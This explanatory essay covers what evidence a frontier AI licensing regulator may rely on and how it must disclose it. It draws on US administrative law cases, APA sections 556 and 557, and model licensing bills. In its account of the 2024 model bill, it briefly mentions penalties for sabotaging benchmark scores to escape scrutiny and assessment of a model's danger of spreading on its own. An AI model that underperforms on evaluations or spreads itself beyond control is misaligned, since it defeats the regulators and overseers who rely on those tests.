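# What evidence a frontier AI licensing regulator may rely on and how it must disclose it

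## Licensing decisions, evidence and the record

A frontier AI licence is the official permission a developer must have to train, hold or release a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Regulators of nuclear plants, aircraft and medicines already require companies to satisfy them before acting. An AI licensing authority would gather a great deal of material from developers, from its own testers and inspectors, and from people who gave it information in confidence. The law of evidence and disclosure determines which of that material the authority can use to support a refusal, and who may read it.

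The proposal dates from about 2023. OpenAI was then openly arguing for licences for powerful models, as the Washington think tank CSIS recounts in *Toward a Federal Framework*. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, listed among the options a licence for deployment and potentially one for development. Their definition of frontier AI covers highly capable models that *could* have capabilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. The "could" is deliberate, because many of the precautions they wanted apply before anyone knows what a model can do. It also means that a licensing regulator will nearly always decide on incomplete evidence. (They conceded that the definition was too loose to regulate by. American bills have mostly fallen back on counting the computation that goes into training.)

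The evidence available to the regulator depends on when the developer needs permission. Before training, there is no model to test, so the regulator has to rely on plans, security arrangements and guesses based on smaller models. Before release, it can run evaluations, which are structured tests of what the model can do or how well its safeguards hold. Anderljung and colleagues describe a range of decisions, from release without restriction, through release with safeguards, to no release, and a licence could carry conditions to match.

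A licensing decision would probably proceed roughly as follows. The developer applies and submits a safety report. Staff check the report, run their own evaluations, and perhaps visit the premises and ask other agencies what they know. Someone drafts a decision, the developer gets some chance to respond, and the head of the agency grants or refuses the licence with reasons. The developer may then go to court. Most of the legal problems concern how much chance the developer gets to respond, since it cannot answer evidence it has never seen.

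### Where the law stands in December 2026

The United States has no general licensing statute for frontier models. Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", as quoted in Built In's *Trump's AI Oversight Executive Order, Explained*. CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order* reports that the order offers a voluntary arrangement under which companies give the government up to 30 days' access before release. The government can still restrict access to models by other means. CSIS notes that ten days after the order, the government used an export control directive to block non-citizens from two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable.

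Several bills in Congress would go further. The closest to a true licence is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September. Wilkins (2026), in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*, reads it as a permit system under a new Department of Artificial Intelligence, with complete access to developers' digital and physical infrastructure. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), describes it as a pause on advanced development until a federal agency exists to protect the public. The FRONTIER Act was introduced on 23 July, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). The *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Trahan shows that it would license outside verifiers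 but not the models themselves, though the Act would also allow emergency orders against imminent catastrophic risk. Senate negotiators also have a draft that would let the federal government block unsafe models, as Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

None of these is law, and any bill Congress has not passed lapses when the new Congress convenes in January 2027. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will then control both chambers and that Representative Lori Trahan is already reworking the FRONTIER Act.

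California already requires frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. New York and Illinois will require the same from the start of 2027, and Illinois will also require independent audits, according to the trade outlet The Paypers. None of the three states requires developers to get a permit before releasing a model.

The European Union's AI Act doesn't require a licence for general-purpose models either, but since August 2026 the European Commission has had the power to demand information, evaluate a model and call for its restriction or withdrawal. CSIS judges that the EU regime covers more models and a wider set of harms than any American state law.

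Britain has no statutory framework for frontier AI, and the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, centres on this gap. The AI Security Institute (AISI), the government's testing body, is not a regulator and relies on voluntary cooperation. The committee notes that this does not guarantee access to models before release, or any action when the government and a company assess a model differently. Several of the ten gaps it identifies concern evidence: no statutory access to models, no independent verification of safety claims, no mandatory incident reports and too little protection for whistleblowers. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*, the committee recommends a regulator separate from AISI, with power to require independent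 verification, pause high-risk training, delay or prohibit deployment and suspend services. Ministers would decide how much risk society should accept, AISI would supply technical evidence, and the regulator would enforce.

Australia announced a regulator of its own on 10 November, on the same day that it released the recommendations of a review into how OpenAI agents got into a government health website. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) lists six proposed duties:

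- security controls at every stage of development and deployment
- identification and management of serious risks
- independent evaluation of models
- rapid notice of incidents to the government
- published safety and security frameworks
- adaptation to new standards as the technology changes

There is no draft law yet, and no threshold for deciding which companies it would cover. An Australian law firm also considers it unsettled how independent evaluators could examine a proprietary model closely enough without exposing commercial secrets.

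Most of these proposals would give the regulator a power to stop a model rather than require developers to get a licence. A developer that needs a licence cannot release its model until the regulator approves it, so the developer loses if there is too little evidence to decide. Where the regulator only has a power to stop, the developer can release the model unless the regulator acts, so the regulator loses if the evidence is insufficient. The disputes over evidence are otherwise much the same in both systems.

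### An invented application

Suppose a country has adopted licensing, and a developer (the applicant) asks for permission to release a new model. Under the regulator's rules, the model may complete no more than 25% of a set of simulated cyberattacks. By the day of the decision, the file contains six items.

- **A.** The developer's safety report, which supports release.
- **B.** The regulator's own test, in which the model completed 6 of 20 simulated attacks, or 30%.
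- **C.** An inspector's notes of an unannounced visit to the developer.
- **D.** A staff specialist's judgement that the safeguards will fail. She has told her colleagues so but has written nothing down.
- **E.** A rival developer's confidential test results.
- **F.** An intelligence report that someone tried to steal the model's weights, the numerical parameters that let whoever holds them run the model.

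Item E is confidential business information, which is commercial material that a company keeps secret and gives the regulator in confidence. Item F is classified information, which the law restricts to people with a security clearance.

The regulator is inclined to refuse. B is formally enough for a refusal, since its 30% result is over the 25% limit, but five successful attacks instead of six would have put the model exactly at the limit. A careful official would therefore want more evidence for the refusal, and the applicant has never seen most of the remaining material in the file. A and B also support opposite conclusions, which is the disagreement between company and government that worried the Commons committee.

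### Formal and informal adjudication

A regulator sets rules for every developer, such as the 25% limit, through rulemaking, and decides individual cases, such as the refusal of this licence, through adjudication. American federal agencies do both under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA) of 1946, which expressly treats licensing as adjudication. The Act has two tracks for adjudication, which differ mostly in how they treat evidence.

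Formal adjudication looks like a trial. An administrative law judge or another presiding official takes testimony and documents, and each side may offer rebuttal and cross-examine witnesses as far as a full and true disclosure of the facts requires. The agency must then base its decision only on the record, which consists of the transcript, the exhibits and the papers filed in the case. The main exception is official notice, by which an agency accepts a fact that no party has put in evidence. An AI regulator might take notice, for instance, that people can often strip the safeguards from a model once its weights are public. If a material part of the decision rests on such a fact, the applicant is entitled to a chance to disprove it. Formal adjudication is required only when another statute calls for a decision "on the record after opportunity for an agency hearing", or uses words that courts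 read the same way.

Everything else is informal adjudication, which accounts for most agency decisions. Officials work from the file and can make enquiries and consult one another without a hearing. The APA requires little beyond prompt notice of a denial and a brief statement of the grounds. Existing licence holders get more protection. Before suspending or revoking a licence, the agency must normally give the holder written notice of the facts and a chance to put matters right, unless the holder acted wilfully or public health, interest or safety requires otherwise. The APA gives first-time applicants no such protection, although the licensing statute or the agency's rules may add some.

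### Judicial review

A court reviews the decision on the record, which in an informal case means the material that was before the agency when it decided, and seldom takes new evidence. After a formal hearing, the court asks whether substantial evidence supports the findings, meaning enough relevant evidence for a reasonable mind to accept the conclusion. In an informal case, it asks whether the decision was "arbitrary" or "capricious", which in practice means asking whether the agency considered the right factors and reasoned sensibly from the facts to the result. American judges have often said that the two tests are much the same on questions of fact.

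The court also judges the decision on the reasons the agency gave at the time, a principle from *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), so lawyers cannot defend a refusal later with a better reason. This could be a problem for item D if the specialist's warning was the deciding factor but the written decision mentions only the 30% score. The judge would then be reviewing a case that rests on one simulated attack.

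European and British law impose similar duties on different legal grounds. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights gives a person the right to be heard before an EU body takes an individual measure against them, the right to see their file, subject to legitimate confidentiality, and the right to be given reasons for the decision. British courts derive much of this from a common-law duty to act fairly, and what that duty requires depends on the circumstances.

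### Due process and *Mathews v. Eldridge*

The US Constitution also guarantees due process, which is the right to notice and a fair chance to respond before the government takes away life, liberty or property. A licence that a company already holds generally counts as property. A company applying for a licence has a weaker claim, because it must point to a law that entitles it to the licence once it meets the conditions, and a statute that gives the regulator wide discretion may not create that entitlement.

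If due process applies, the next problem is how much process is due, and for that courts use the test from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). George Eldridge had been receiving Social Security disability benefits. Officials reviewed his case on paper, told him they had tentatively concluded that his disability had ended, considered his written reply and stopped the payments. He argued that they owed him an evidentiary hearing first. The Supreme Court disagreed, and it weighed three things to get there:

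1. the private interest at stake;
2. the risk that the existing procedure will produce a mistake, and how much an extra safeguard would probably reduce that risk;
3. the government's interest, including the cost and burden of the extra safeguard.

*Mathews v. Eldridge* is mostly cited as authority for deciding without a full hearing first. It is good authority for that, but much weaker authority for deciding without disclosure. Eldridge got no hearing before his benefits were stopped, but the agency's practice was to tell recipients its reasons, summarise the most relevant evidence and let their representatives see everything it had relied on. A full hearing was also available afterwards. The Court counted all of this in the procedure's favour.

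In the invented application, the developer has a lot of money at stake, but waiting six months does not put it in the position of someone who cannot pay the rent. The government's interest is also large, and for item F it includes the safety of whoever supplied the intelligence. The items differ on the second factor, which includes how much disclosure would reduce the risk of error. If the applicant received the logs of test B, its engineers might find that one simulated target was misconfigured and that a "success" had been wrongly counted. The score would then fall to 5 of 20 and the model would pass. Disclosing item F might reduce the risk of error less, or it might reduce it more if the developer's security team could explain that the supposed theft was an exercise it had ordered. The regulator can't easily tell which on its own, and *Mathews* gives the three factors no weights, so reasonable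 judges can apply it to the same file and disagree.

### Use, record, show, publish

People who argue about secret evidence tend to conflate four questions: whether the regulator may use the evidence, whether it must record it, whether it must show it to the applicant, and whether it must publish it.

A regulator can hold a document that it is barred from using. Piper Alderman reports that Australia's parliamentary committee on AI has recommended wider "limited use protections", which would restrict how far the government could use a company's voluntary disclosures in enforcement against it. Such a rule is meant to get companies to report early, but officials may then have to make decisions as if they did not know something important. The American voluntary scheme could raise the same difficulty. CyberScoop describes the scheme's testing as subject to use and nondisclosure requirements, so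 a future licensing agency might not be free to add the results to its own files.

The regulator's duty to record evidence is separate from its duty to show it to the applicant. D fails the duty to record because it is a judgement that exists only in conversation, so nobody else can examine it. F could satisfy that duty without being shown to the applicant, because it could go into a sealed part of the record that only a judge reads.

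The regulator can disclose evidence to different extents. It might hand over the whole document, provide a redacted copy, or let the applicant's lawyers read it if they promise not to tell their client what it says. It might also supply a gist, which is a summary of secret evidence full enough for the affected party to answer it. E is hard to disclose because the applicant's engineers are the obvious people to check a rival's test results, but the rival will especially want to keep the results from them. Even B may not be straightforward. CyberScoop reports that, under the 2026 executive order, agencies are to develop classified benchmarks for advanced hacking capability. If the regulator used one of those, it could tell the applicant the score but not the questions.

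Publication raises different concerns from disclosure to the applicant, because competitors and attackers can read whatever is published. An applicant can therefore be entitled to see an item that the public is not entitled to see. The applicant wrote A, for example, but may strongly object to its appearing on a government website. The FRONTIER Act would allow redactions from its transparency reports for trade secrets, security and other reasons.

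In formal adjudication, the agency can use only what is in the record, and the parties ordinarily see the record, so a yes to the first question almost requires a yes to the next two. In informal adjudication, the three answers are less closely linked, and most of the argument is about how closely linked they should be.

Under the strictest view of fairness, a regulator may decide only on evidence the applicant has seen, so it may not rely on D, E or F until it finds a form in which it can disclose them. Those who put more trust in the agency would let it rely on its own expertise and inspections, including B, C and a written version of D, because that knowledge is the reason for having a specialist regulator. Those concerned with security would let the regulator act on material such as F without showing it to the applicant, provided there is a substitute check. Those who focus on the people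 who bear the risk would have the regulator show the evidence to the public as well, whether it grants or refuses the licence.

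## The view that a regulator may decide only on evidence the applicant has seen

A developer about to lose its licence is the most likely to find mistakes in the evidence, because it has the strongest reason to look for them. The regulator's staff could also find a misconfigured target in test B, but they built the test and presumably believe that it works. A court can't make up for the developer's lack of access later, because without the logs in the record the judge sees only the score.

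The strict view requires a regulator that intends to rely on a fact to disclose it to the applicant in time for the applicant to answer. It doesn't require evidence that would satisfy a criminal court. American judges developed the rule in the 1920s and 1930s, in disputes over railways, stockyards and telephone bills, and Congress wrote much of it into the Administrative Procedure Act in 1946.

### *Abilene* and *Morgan*

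The first of these cases is the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States and Interstate Commerce Commission v. Abilene & Southern Railway Company* (1924). The Interstate Commerce Commission, which then regulated railways, wanted to save a failing line, the Kansas City, Mexico & Orient. It ordered thirteen connecting railways to give up between 10% and 30% of their shares of the revenue from joint traffic, and gave the money to the Orient. Some of the figures behind the order came from annual reports that the thirteen railways had filed themselves. Nobody had put the reports in evidence, though the hearing examiner had remarked that it would no doubt be necessary to refer to them.

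The Court held the order void. The railways did not claim that the reports were unreliable, and they knew what they had filed, but they did not know which of the many figures the Commission would use against them. Justice Louis Brandeis wrote that such a general warning was equivalent to no notice at all. The applicant must therefore know that a document is evidence in the case, and which part of it is, even if the applicant has already seen the document or wrote it.

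The remedy was not very burdensome. The Commission's rules already required parties to cite reports by item, or by page and line. Brandeis pointed out that if officials noticed an important figure after the hearing had closed, they could reopen the hearing and introduce it.

The government lost the *Morgan* litigation even though extensive evidence was properly in the record. The Secretary of Agriculture had capped the charges of agencies that sold livestock at the Kansas City Stock Yards. The hearings produced about 10,000 pages of testimony and more than 1,000 pages of statistical exhibits, but the government filed no brief, proposed no findings and turned down the agencies' request for a tentative report. The department's Bureau of Animal Industry, which had presented the government's case, then wrote 180 findings and discussed them privately with the Secretary. He signed them with a few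 changes to the rates. The agencies first saw the findings when they received the order.

In 1936 the U.S. Supreme Court held that the officer who decides a case must consider and appraise the evidence. When the case came back, *Morgan et al. v. United States et al* (1938) added that a hearing includes a reasonable opportunity to know the other side's claims and meet them. Under this rule, an AI regulator could not refuse a licence after disclosing only a million lines of test logs. It would first have to tell the applicant what it thinks the logs prove, for instance that the model broke into six targets without human help.

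The Court did not require any particular document. The Secretary could have exchanged proposed findings with the agencies and heard argument on them or, in a small enough case, heard the evidence himself and decided immediately.

### *Ohio Bell* and the undisclosed prices

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Ohio Bell Telephone Co. v. Public Utilities Commission of Ohio* (1937) is the most useful of these cases for thinking about AI tests, because the regulator published its result, the percentages behind it and the names of several sources, but withheld the underlying figures.

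The company had raised its telephone rates in the early 1920s. State law let it collect a disputed increase while the case continued if it posted a bond to repay whatever the Commission later found excessive. The Commission allowed the company a percentage return on the value of its property, so it first had to value the property. It announced a valuation date of 30 June 1925 and spent years taking evidence. In January 1934 it valued the property used in telephone service within Ohio at $93,707,488.

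The same report also valued the property for each year from 1926 to 1933, which the company had not expected. The Commission took no evidence on those values. It multiplied the 1925 figure by a percentage meant to reflect price changes since then. For land, it looked at tax values in the communities where the company had its largest holdings. For buildings and labour, it used price indices from *Engineering News Record*, a construction magazine. For equipment, it relied heavily on an Illinois federal court's findings about the prices of Western Electric, an affiliate of the company, and those findings weren't in evidence either.

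A lower valuation meant lower permitted earnings and therefore a larger refund. The Commission reached these figures:

| Year | Value as a share of the June 1925 value | Permitted return | Excess earnings found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1925 | 100% (base) | 7% | $1,822,647 |
| 1926 | 98.73% | 7% | $2,041,483 |
| 1927 | 95.7% | 7% | $1,986,610 |
| 1928 | 95% | 7% | $1,925,301 |
| 1929 | 96.3% | 7% | $1,463,347 |
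| 1930 | 92.2% | 6.5% | $1,481,689 |
| 1931 | 86.6% | 6.5% | $1,659,760 |
| 1932 | 76.8% | 5.5% | $908,335 |
| 1933 | 79.1% | 5.5% | nothing |

The excess totaled $13,289,172, and the Commission ordered the company to refund $11,832,264 of it, the part it attributed to rates collected under bond.

The undisclosed data mattered much more in some years than in others. On the 1925 valuation, the fall to 98.73% took only about $83,000 off the permitted earnings for 1926, when the supposed excess was over $2 million. The fall to 76.8% took off about $1.2 million for 1932, which is more than the entire excess for that year. Without the price adjustment, the company would apparently have owed nothing for 1932. (These are rough sums, because they ignore property that the company added or retired after 1925.)

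The company asked for the documents so that it could check them and reply. The Commission refused, and the Ohio Supreme Court upheld its order.

In the US Supreme Court, Justice Benjamin Cardozo first addressed the Commission's defence that it had taken judicial notice of the prices. Judicial notice lets a court accept common knowledge without proof. Cardozo agreed that a court could notice the Depression and a general fall in values. But the dispute was about how far the price of a particular material fell in a particular year, which is a matter for experts, who may disagree. Even when a court properly takes notice of a fact, the other side may normally still try to disprove it.

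He thought the secrecy was worse than the misuse of judicial notice. If the Commission had copied the price lists into its findings, the company could at least have challenged what it deduced from them on appeal. But the Ohio court could review only the record, which didn't include the lists, and the judges had accepted the Commission's account of what it had found. The state fell back on the Western Electric prices, arguing that the evidence behind them was in the record for other purposes. But by the company's calculation, equipment made up less than 30% of the value of its plant, and nobody outside the Commission knew how much weight it had given those prices.

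The Court reversed and sent the case back for further proceedings. It did not ask whether the percentages were right.

Cardozo wrote that convenience and expediency could not excuse the denial of a fair hearing, but the holding is narrower than that language suggests. Ohio wanted the company to refund money it had already collected, and the company's interest in keeping that money was stronger than an applicant's hope of a first licence. Cardozo also said the question would be different if the company could have brought a separate lawsuit and had the order suspended in the meantime, which an AI statute could allow. The 1938 *Morgan* decision relied on an Act that required a "full hearing", and since *Mathews* the courts have weighed the burden of extra procedure when they apply the due process clause. An applicant who wants the strict rule today would therefore have a better chance of finding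 it in a statute than in the due process clause.

### Section 556, clause by clause

Section 556 of the U.S. Code's *Administrative Procedure Act* contains the statutory version. It applies only to formal adjudication.

Subsection (d) starts with the burden of proof, which normally lies on whoever proposes the order. In a licence application, that is the developer. The Department of Justice's *Attorney General's Manual on the Administrative Procedure Act* (1947), the government's guide to the new Act, noted some indication that the burden was only a duty to produce evidence first. The Supreme Court decided in *Director v. Greenwich Collieries* (1994) that it is a duty to persuade, so the developer loses if the evidence is evenly balanced.

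The agency may then receive "any oral or documentary evidence", though it must have a policy of excluding material that is irrelevant, immaterial or unduly repetitious. Hearsay, a statement made outside the hearing and offered as proof of what it asserts, is admissible. Courts restrict hearsay partly to protect lay jurors, whom agency hearings don't have. But the agency must base its final order on the whole record, or on the parts a party cites. The order must also have the support of "reliable, probative, and substantial evidence", so evidence that is admissible may still be too weak to decide the case.

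In *Richardson v. Perales* (1971), the Supreme Court held that written medical reports could be substantial evidence against a disability claim even though they were hearsay. Pedro Perales had claimed benefits for a back injury, and his own doctor testified for him. Several other doctors had examined him, some at the government's request, and they submitted unfavorable reports but did not testify. The Court relied on the doctors' professional independence and on the fact that each had examined Perales personally. Perales and his lawyer had also been able to read the reports and could have had the doctors summoned for questioning, but never asked. An AI regulator could therefore base a refusal on a written evaluation report without calling the evaluators, as long as the applicant can read the report and has a chance to question them.

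Subsection (d) also gives parties the rights to rebuttal and cross-examination, and the presiding official decides how much cross-examination the facts require. For initial licences, rulemaking, and claims for money or benefits, the agency may take some or all of the evidence in writing if this does not prejudice a party.

Subsection (e) limits the decision to the record, which the agency must make available to the parties, who pay the lawful cost of copies. Under this rule, the Ohio Commission could have used its price lists only by introducing them into evidence or taking official notice of their contents.

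### Taking official notice properly

Official notice under the APA covers more facts than the judicial notice that Cardozo discussed. *Official Notice and the Administrative Process* (Rodriguez, 1990) explains that the law treats a trial judge as a layman on everything except law, so the judge can notice only facts that are beyond reasonable dispute. Agencies employ specialists, so the APA lets them notice facts that others might dispute, subject to the parties' right of reply.

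Procedural rules differ on which facts a decision-maker may officially notice. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Official notice* rule for one class of federal hearings allows only the traditional matters of judicial notice. Oregon Administrative Rules' *Judicial Notice and Official Notice of Facts* extends to general, technical or scientific facts within the administrative law judge's specialised knowledge. An AI regulator would need something like the Oregon rule, since very little about frontier models is common knowledge.

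The kind of fact the agency notices also matters. The legal scholar Kenneth Culp Davis distinguished adjudicative facts, which concern the particular parties, from legislative facts, which are general and inform decisions about law or policy. The APA allows notice of both, but LSU Law's *Evidence* points out that refusing cross-examination is more likely to harm a party when the fact is adjudicative. For example, the fact that people can often strip the safeguards from a model whose weights are public is general. But if the regulator "noticed" that this applicant's safeguards would fail within a week, it would be repeating Ohio's mistake.

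Taken together, the statute, the 1947 manual and the earlier cases suggest the following procedure:

1. Write the fact down precisely enough for someone to disprove it. "Open models are dangerous" would not do.
2. Check that it is a technical or scientific fact within the agency's field. If it is really a contested claim about this applicant, introduce evidence instead.
3. Put the source in the record, with the page or the dataset.
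4. Tell the applicant, preferably before the hearing ends. The Department of Justice accepted that an agency could take notice as late as the final decision, provided that it specified the facts.
5. If the applicant asks in time, let it answer, and reopen the hearing if necessary. Rodriguez knew of no court that had required oral testimony or cross-examination at this stage.
6. Rule on the answer and record the ruling. If the applicant fails to disprove the fact, it supports a finding in the same way as ordinary evidence.

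### Contacts outside the record

A regulator could follow all of this and still decide after a private telephone call. Congress addressed this in 1976 by adding section 557(d) to the APA.

Under section 557(d), an interested person outside the agency and an official who is likely to take part in deciding a formal case may not privately discuss its merits. The ban begins when the agency announces the hearing, at the latest, or earlier for anyone who knows the announcement is coming. It doesn't cover requests for a status report. An official who receives a forbidden letter or call must put the letter, or a note of what the caller said, on the public record, along with any reply. If a party knowingly broke the rule, the agency may treat that as sufficient ground to decide against that party, where this is consistent with justice and the policy of the licensing statute.

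The ban does not stop officials from talking to their colleagues. Section 554(d) generally keeps staff who investigate or prosecute a case from advising on the decision, but the text in Open Casebook exempts applications for initial licences. The regulator's testers could therefore discuss a new application in private with the person who decides it. On the strict view, they could explain the evidence but not add to it.

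### The six items under the strict rule

The regulator can easily use the developer's own safety report, but *Abilene* still applies. If officials think a table in an appendix undermines the case for release, they have to identify the table and say what they take it to show.

B is usable if the regulator discloses the test as well as the score. An applicant who learns only that its model scored 30% on a named benchmark is in much the same position as Ohio Bell, which was given a set of percentages and the name of a magazine. The applicant also needs the logs, the configuration of the targets and the rule for counting a success. If the benchmark is classified, the regulator would have to find another one under the strict view.

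The inspector's notes in C are admissible, even though they are hearsay unless the inspector testifies. The applicant should get a copy and, if it disputes what the inspector saw, a chance to ask about it.

D becomes evidence only when the specialist puts her judgement into the record. She could file a short report explaining why she expects the safeguards to fail, and the applicant could reply. The regulator can't simply take notice of her opinion, because it is a contested prediction about this applicant. In *Seacoast v. Costle* (1978), a federal appeals court objected when agency experts filled gaps in a record from their own knowledge.

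With E, the strict view starts to limit the regulator, which can't use the rival's results while the rival insists on secrecy. The regulator could ask the rival to release them, or run a similar test itself and disclose that. If the rival sends the results privately to the officials deciding the case, and the agency has already announced a hearing, section 557(d) would on its face require the officials to put them on the public record, which the rival presumably doesn't want.

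The regulator has to leave F out of its decision. It could still use the intelligence report as a lead, because the cases are about the facts on which an order rests. It could send an inspector to examine how the developer protects its weights and rely on what the inspector finds. But an inspection takes time, and an attempted theft may leave nothing for an inspector to see.

Without E and F, the regulator has A, B, C and a written version of D. That would probably support a refusal, because B is over the limit and the applicant has the burden of proof. But an official who has read F might refuse because of it and cite only B in her decision. *Chenery* confines the court to the reasons she gave, and in 1938 the U.S. Supreme Court agreed that judges should not probe the Secretary's mental processes if he had given the hearing the law required. The strict rule could therefore produce a record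 that supports the refusal but leaves out the real reason. The regulator could reduce this risk by keeping secret material away from whoever makes the decision, though it would then need separate staff to handle that material.

### Whether the strict rule is too slow

Critics usually complain that trial procedure takes too long and favours whoever can afford the most lawyers. The strict view's leading cases support this complaint. Ohio began its company-wide investigation in October 1924, and the Supreme Court sent the case back in April 1937 with the refunds for 1925 still unsettled. The stockyard inquiry opened in April 1930, and the Court struck down the resulting order eight years later. Delays this long would be a problem in AI licensing because a frontier model may be out of date within months.

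Delay hurts a developer that needs permission to release a model, because it loses money while it waits. But if the regulator has to hold a hearing before it can withdraw a licence, a rich developer can keep selling access to the model while its lawyers ask for more time.

Defenders of the strict view can answer that disclosure doesn't require a trial. Section 556(d) allows written evidence for initial licences, and the invented case concerns an initial licence. The Department of Justice thought written evidence suited technical and statistical material, because witnesses' truthfulness and demeanour typically don't matter there. It cited the Civil Aeronautics Board, then the airline regulator, which was already using written evidence to shorten its hearings. It also thought that a party with enough opportunity for rebuttal would seldom suffer prejudice.

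An AI regulator could do the same. It might send the developer the logs of test B and a draft decision, allow three weeks for a written reply, and permit oral questions only where the result depends on someone's judgement, such as whether a half-finished attack counted as a success. Most of the delay in Ohio came from valuing a telephone company, and handing over the tax figures and the magazine's price indices would have added very little.

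This seems a good answer to A to D for new applications. It doesn't work for revoking an existing licence, because the written-evidence exception covers only initial licences. It also doesn't do much about unequal resources. A small applicant may receive gigabytes of logs and have nobody to read them, while a large one can send more rebuttal than the regulator's staff can check. It doesn't resolve E and F either, because the obstacle there isn't the length of the hearing.

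## The view that a regulator may use its own expertise and inspections

Legislatures set up specialist agencies partly so that someone in government knows an industry as well as the companies do. James Landis, a former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), made the classic case for such agencies in *The Administrative Process* (1938), arguing that regulating an industry takes people who give it their full attention, which judges and legislators cannot give.

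The staff of an AI regulator would soon know things that no party would put in evidence. An engineer who has tested fifteen models will have seen safeguards that looked sound in the developer's report fail after a day of determined attack, and will know how far a score can rise when testers give a model better tools. The developer has little reason to volunteer this, and a licence application may have no opponent who would. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, accepts in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* that the frontier labs have deep technical expertise, but insists that those who might benefit from weak oversight cannot write the rules. A regulator that couldn't use what its staff had learned would mostly have to rely on the developer's methods to check the evidence it was given.

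AI also changes faster than officials can write standards for it. A regulator may need a year to draft a test standard and consult on it, and by then developers may be releasing models the drafters hadn't imagined. A specialist can respond the same week a new kind of attack appears.

American courts give agencies some room to rely on their own expertise. In *Baltimore Gas v. NRDC* (1983), a case about nuclear waste, the Supreme Court said that judges should defer most when an agency makes predictions within its expertise at the frontiers of science. The Court added in *Marsh v. Oregon Natural Resources Council* (1989) that an agency may rely on the reasonable opinions of its own qualified experts when specialists disagree. In both cases, though, the agency had written its reasoning down.

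### The Center for AI Policy's model bills

The Center for AI Policy (CAIP), a Washington group that has since run out of funding and stopped most of its work, drafted two model bills for Congress that show what an expert AI regulator might look like.

The Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 would have created a Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Administration. When the bill came out, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz went through it section by section in *RTFB*. The bill sorts AI systems into tiers of concern. A system is "high-concern" if it has a capability that could pose a major security risk or is at or very near the frontier. Its developer would need four permits and would have to reapply after a substantial change.

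| Permit | What it covers | What the agency would score |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | One collection of hardware | Checks on customers, cybersecurity, protection against physical theft |
| Training | One system, with features declared in advance | Intended capabilities, the case that they are safe, a theory predicting how they will develop, plans to halt if the predictions fail |
| Model weights | One set of weights | Protection against theft, limits on access, how dangerous the weights are |
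| Deployment | One final version, for a stated set of users | Evidence of alignment, monitoring and shutdown plans, the danger that the model could spread on its own |

The agency would also score the applicant on its plans for insurance and incident reporting, how well it had shown it could forecast capabilities, and its "resources, abilities, reputation and willingness" to carry out its plans. The bill leaves the agency to decide how many points each item is worth and how many an applicant needs, and to update the criteria at least once a year.

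A panel of three human "AI Judges" would decide each application within 60 days, if the agency had the capacity. The agency would choose the judges at random, and private technical evaluators would assist them. The panel could also attach conditions or ask for revisions. An unsuccessful applicant could appeal to a fixed board, which could consider the issues afresh, and then to the courts. Mowshowitz thought this gave companies too many attempts. Criminal courts allow repeated appeals mainly to avoid punishing the innocent, whereas the worst error in licensing is to release a dangerous model.

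Much of the evidence would still come from developers. The developer of a "medium-concern" system, for example, would have to test it every month, and to report the result and stop training if the system reached 80% on any specified benchmark. Knowingly lying on an application would be a felony, and sabotaging a benchmark score to escape scrutiny would be a misdemeanour. The agency would also gather its own information by tracking high-performance chips, and could require outside audits or penetration tests, in which hired experts try to break into a system.

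Section 6 expects the agency to "rapidly develop comparative expertise" in evaluating risks, and authorises it to make policy judgements about which safety measures are necessary. If the agency made a definition or scoring criterion stricter, a court could not undo the change without "clear and convincing evidence" that undoing it would pose no major security risk, or that the agency had exceeded its authority. A developer would therefore have to prove the absence of a risk, using evidence that the agency largely controls. One commenter on *A New Bill Offer Has Arrived*, a forum copy of Mowshowitz's post, called the section a one-way ratchet because the agency could tighten its rules almost freely but would need to make findings before loosening them. The restriction on courts applies to the agency's rules, however, and a developer who lost a permit decision could still argue that the evidence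 didn't support it.

CAIP moved much of the expert work outside government in its second draft, the Responsible AI Act of 2025. *Model Legislation* (2025) summarizes the approach as "permitting based on independent private audits". Independent auditors would have to confirm that a system had adequate safeguards before its developer could get a deployment permit (Center for AI Policy, 2025). A Frontier AI Administration would review the audit and could demand more safeguards. Developers that spend less than $1 billion on training would be exempt.

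An audit is easier to record than the impressions of a panel, because it is a document with an author. But a regulator that only reviews audits learns less about the models first-hand, so an official who doubts an audit may not know enough to say why.

### Discretion and favoured insiders

Mowshowitz supports permits for dangerous models and thought the 2024 bill serious and well drafted, but he worried that under its scoring a developer could follow every rule and still lose its permit because officials disliked it. He could imagine the agency refusing Elon Musk, or shutting out newcomers. A company might also spend a large sum on a model without knowing what score it needed. He wanted more of the scored items to be fixed requirements.

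He also warned that developers would hire lawyers to find a way round any fixed technical rule. If officials weren't allowed to ask whether a developer was acting in bad faith, the rules would have to be much stricter for everybody.

The bill contains some protection against favouritism. Senior officials could not own AI stocks or have worked at a frontier lab in the previous three years, and random selection would make it hard for a company to cultivate its judges. These rules guard against corruption better than against bias from familiarity. A panel could honestly give a well-known lab higher marks because its staff had dealt with the lab's engineers before and trusted them.

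CAIP's director, Green-Lowe (2024), replied in *Letter to the Editor of Reason Magazine* to Neil Chilson, who had called the bill authoritarian. Green-Lowe said that the bill exempted harmless systems such as weather forecasting models, spared open-source projects the application fees and required regulators to treat open approaches fairly. This reply is about which systems the bill covers, and it doesn't address the complaint that officials could mark an applicant down for its reputation.

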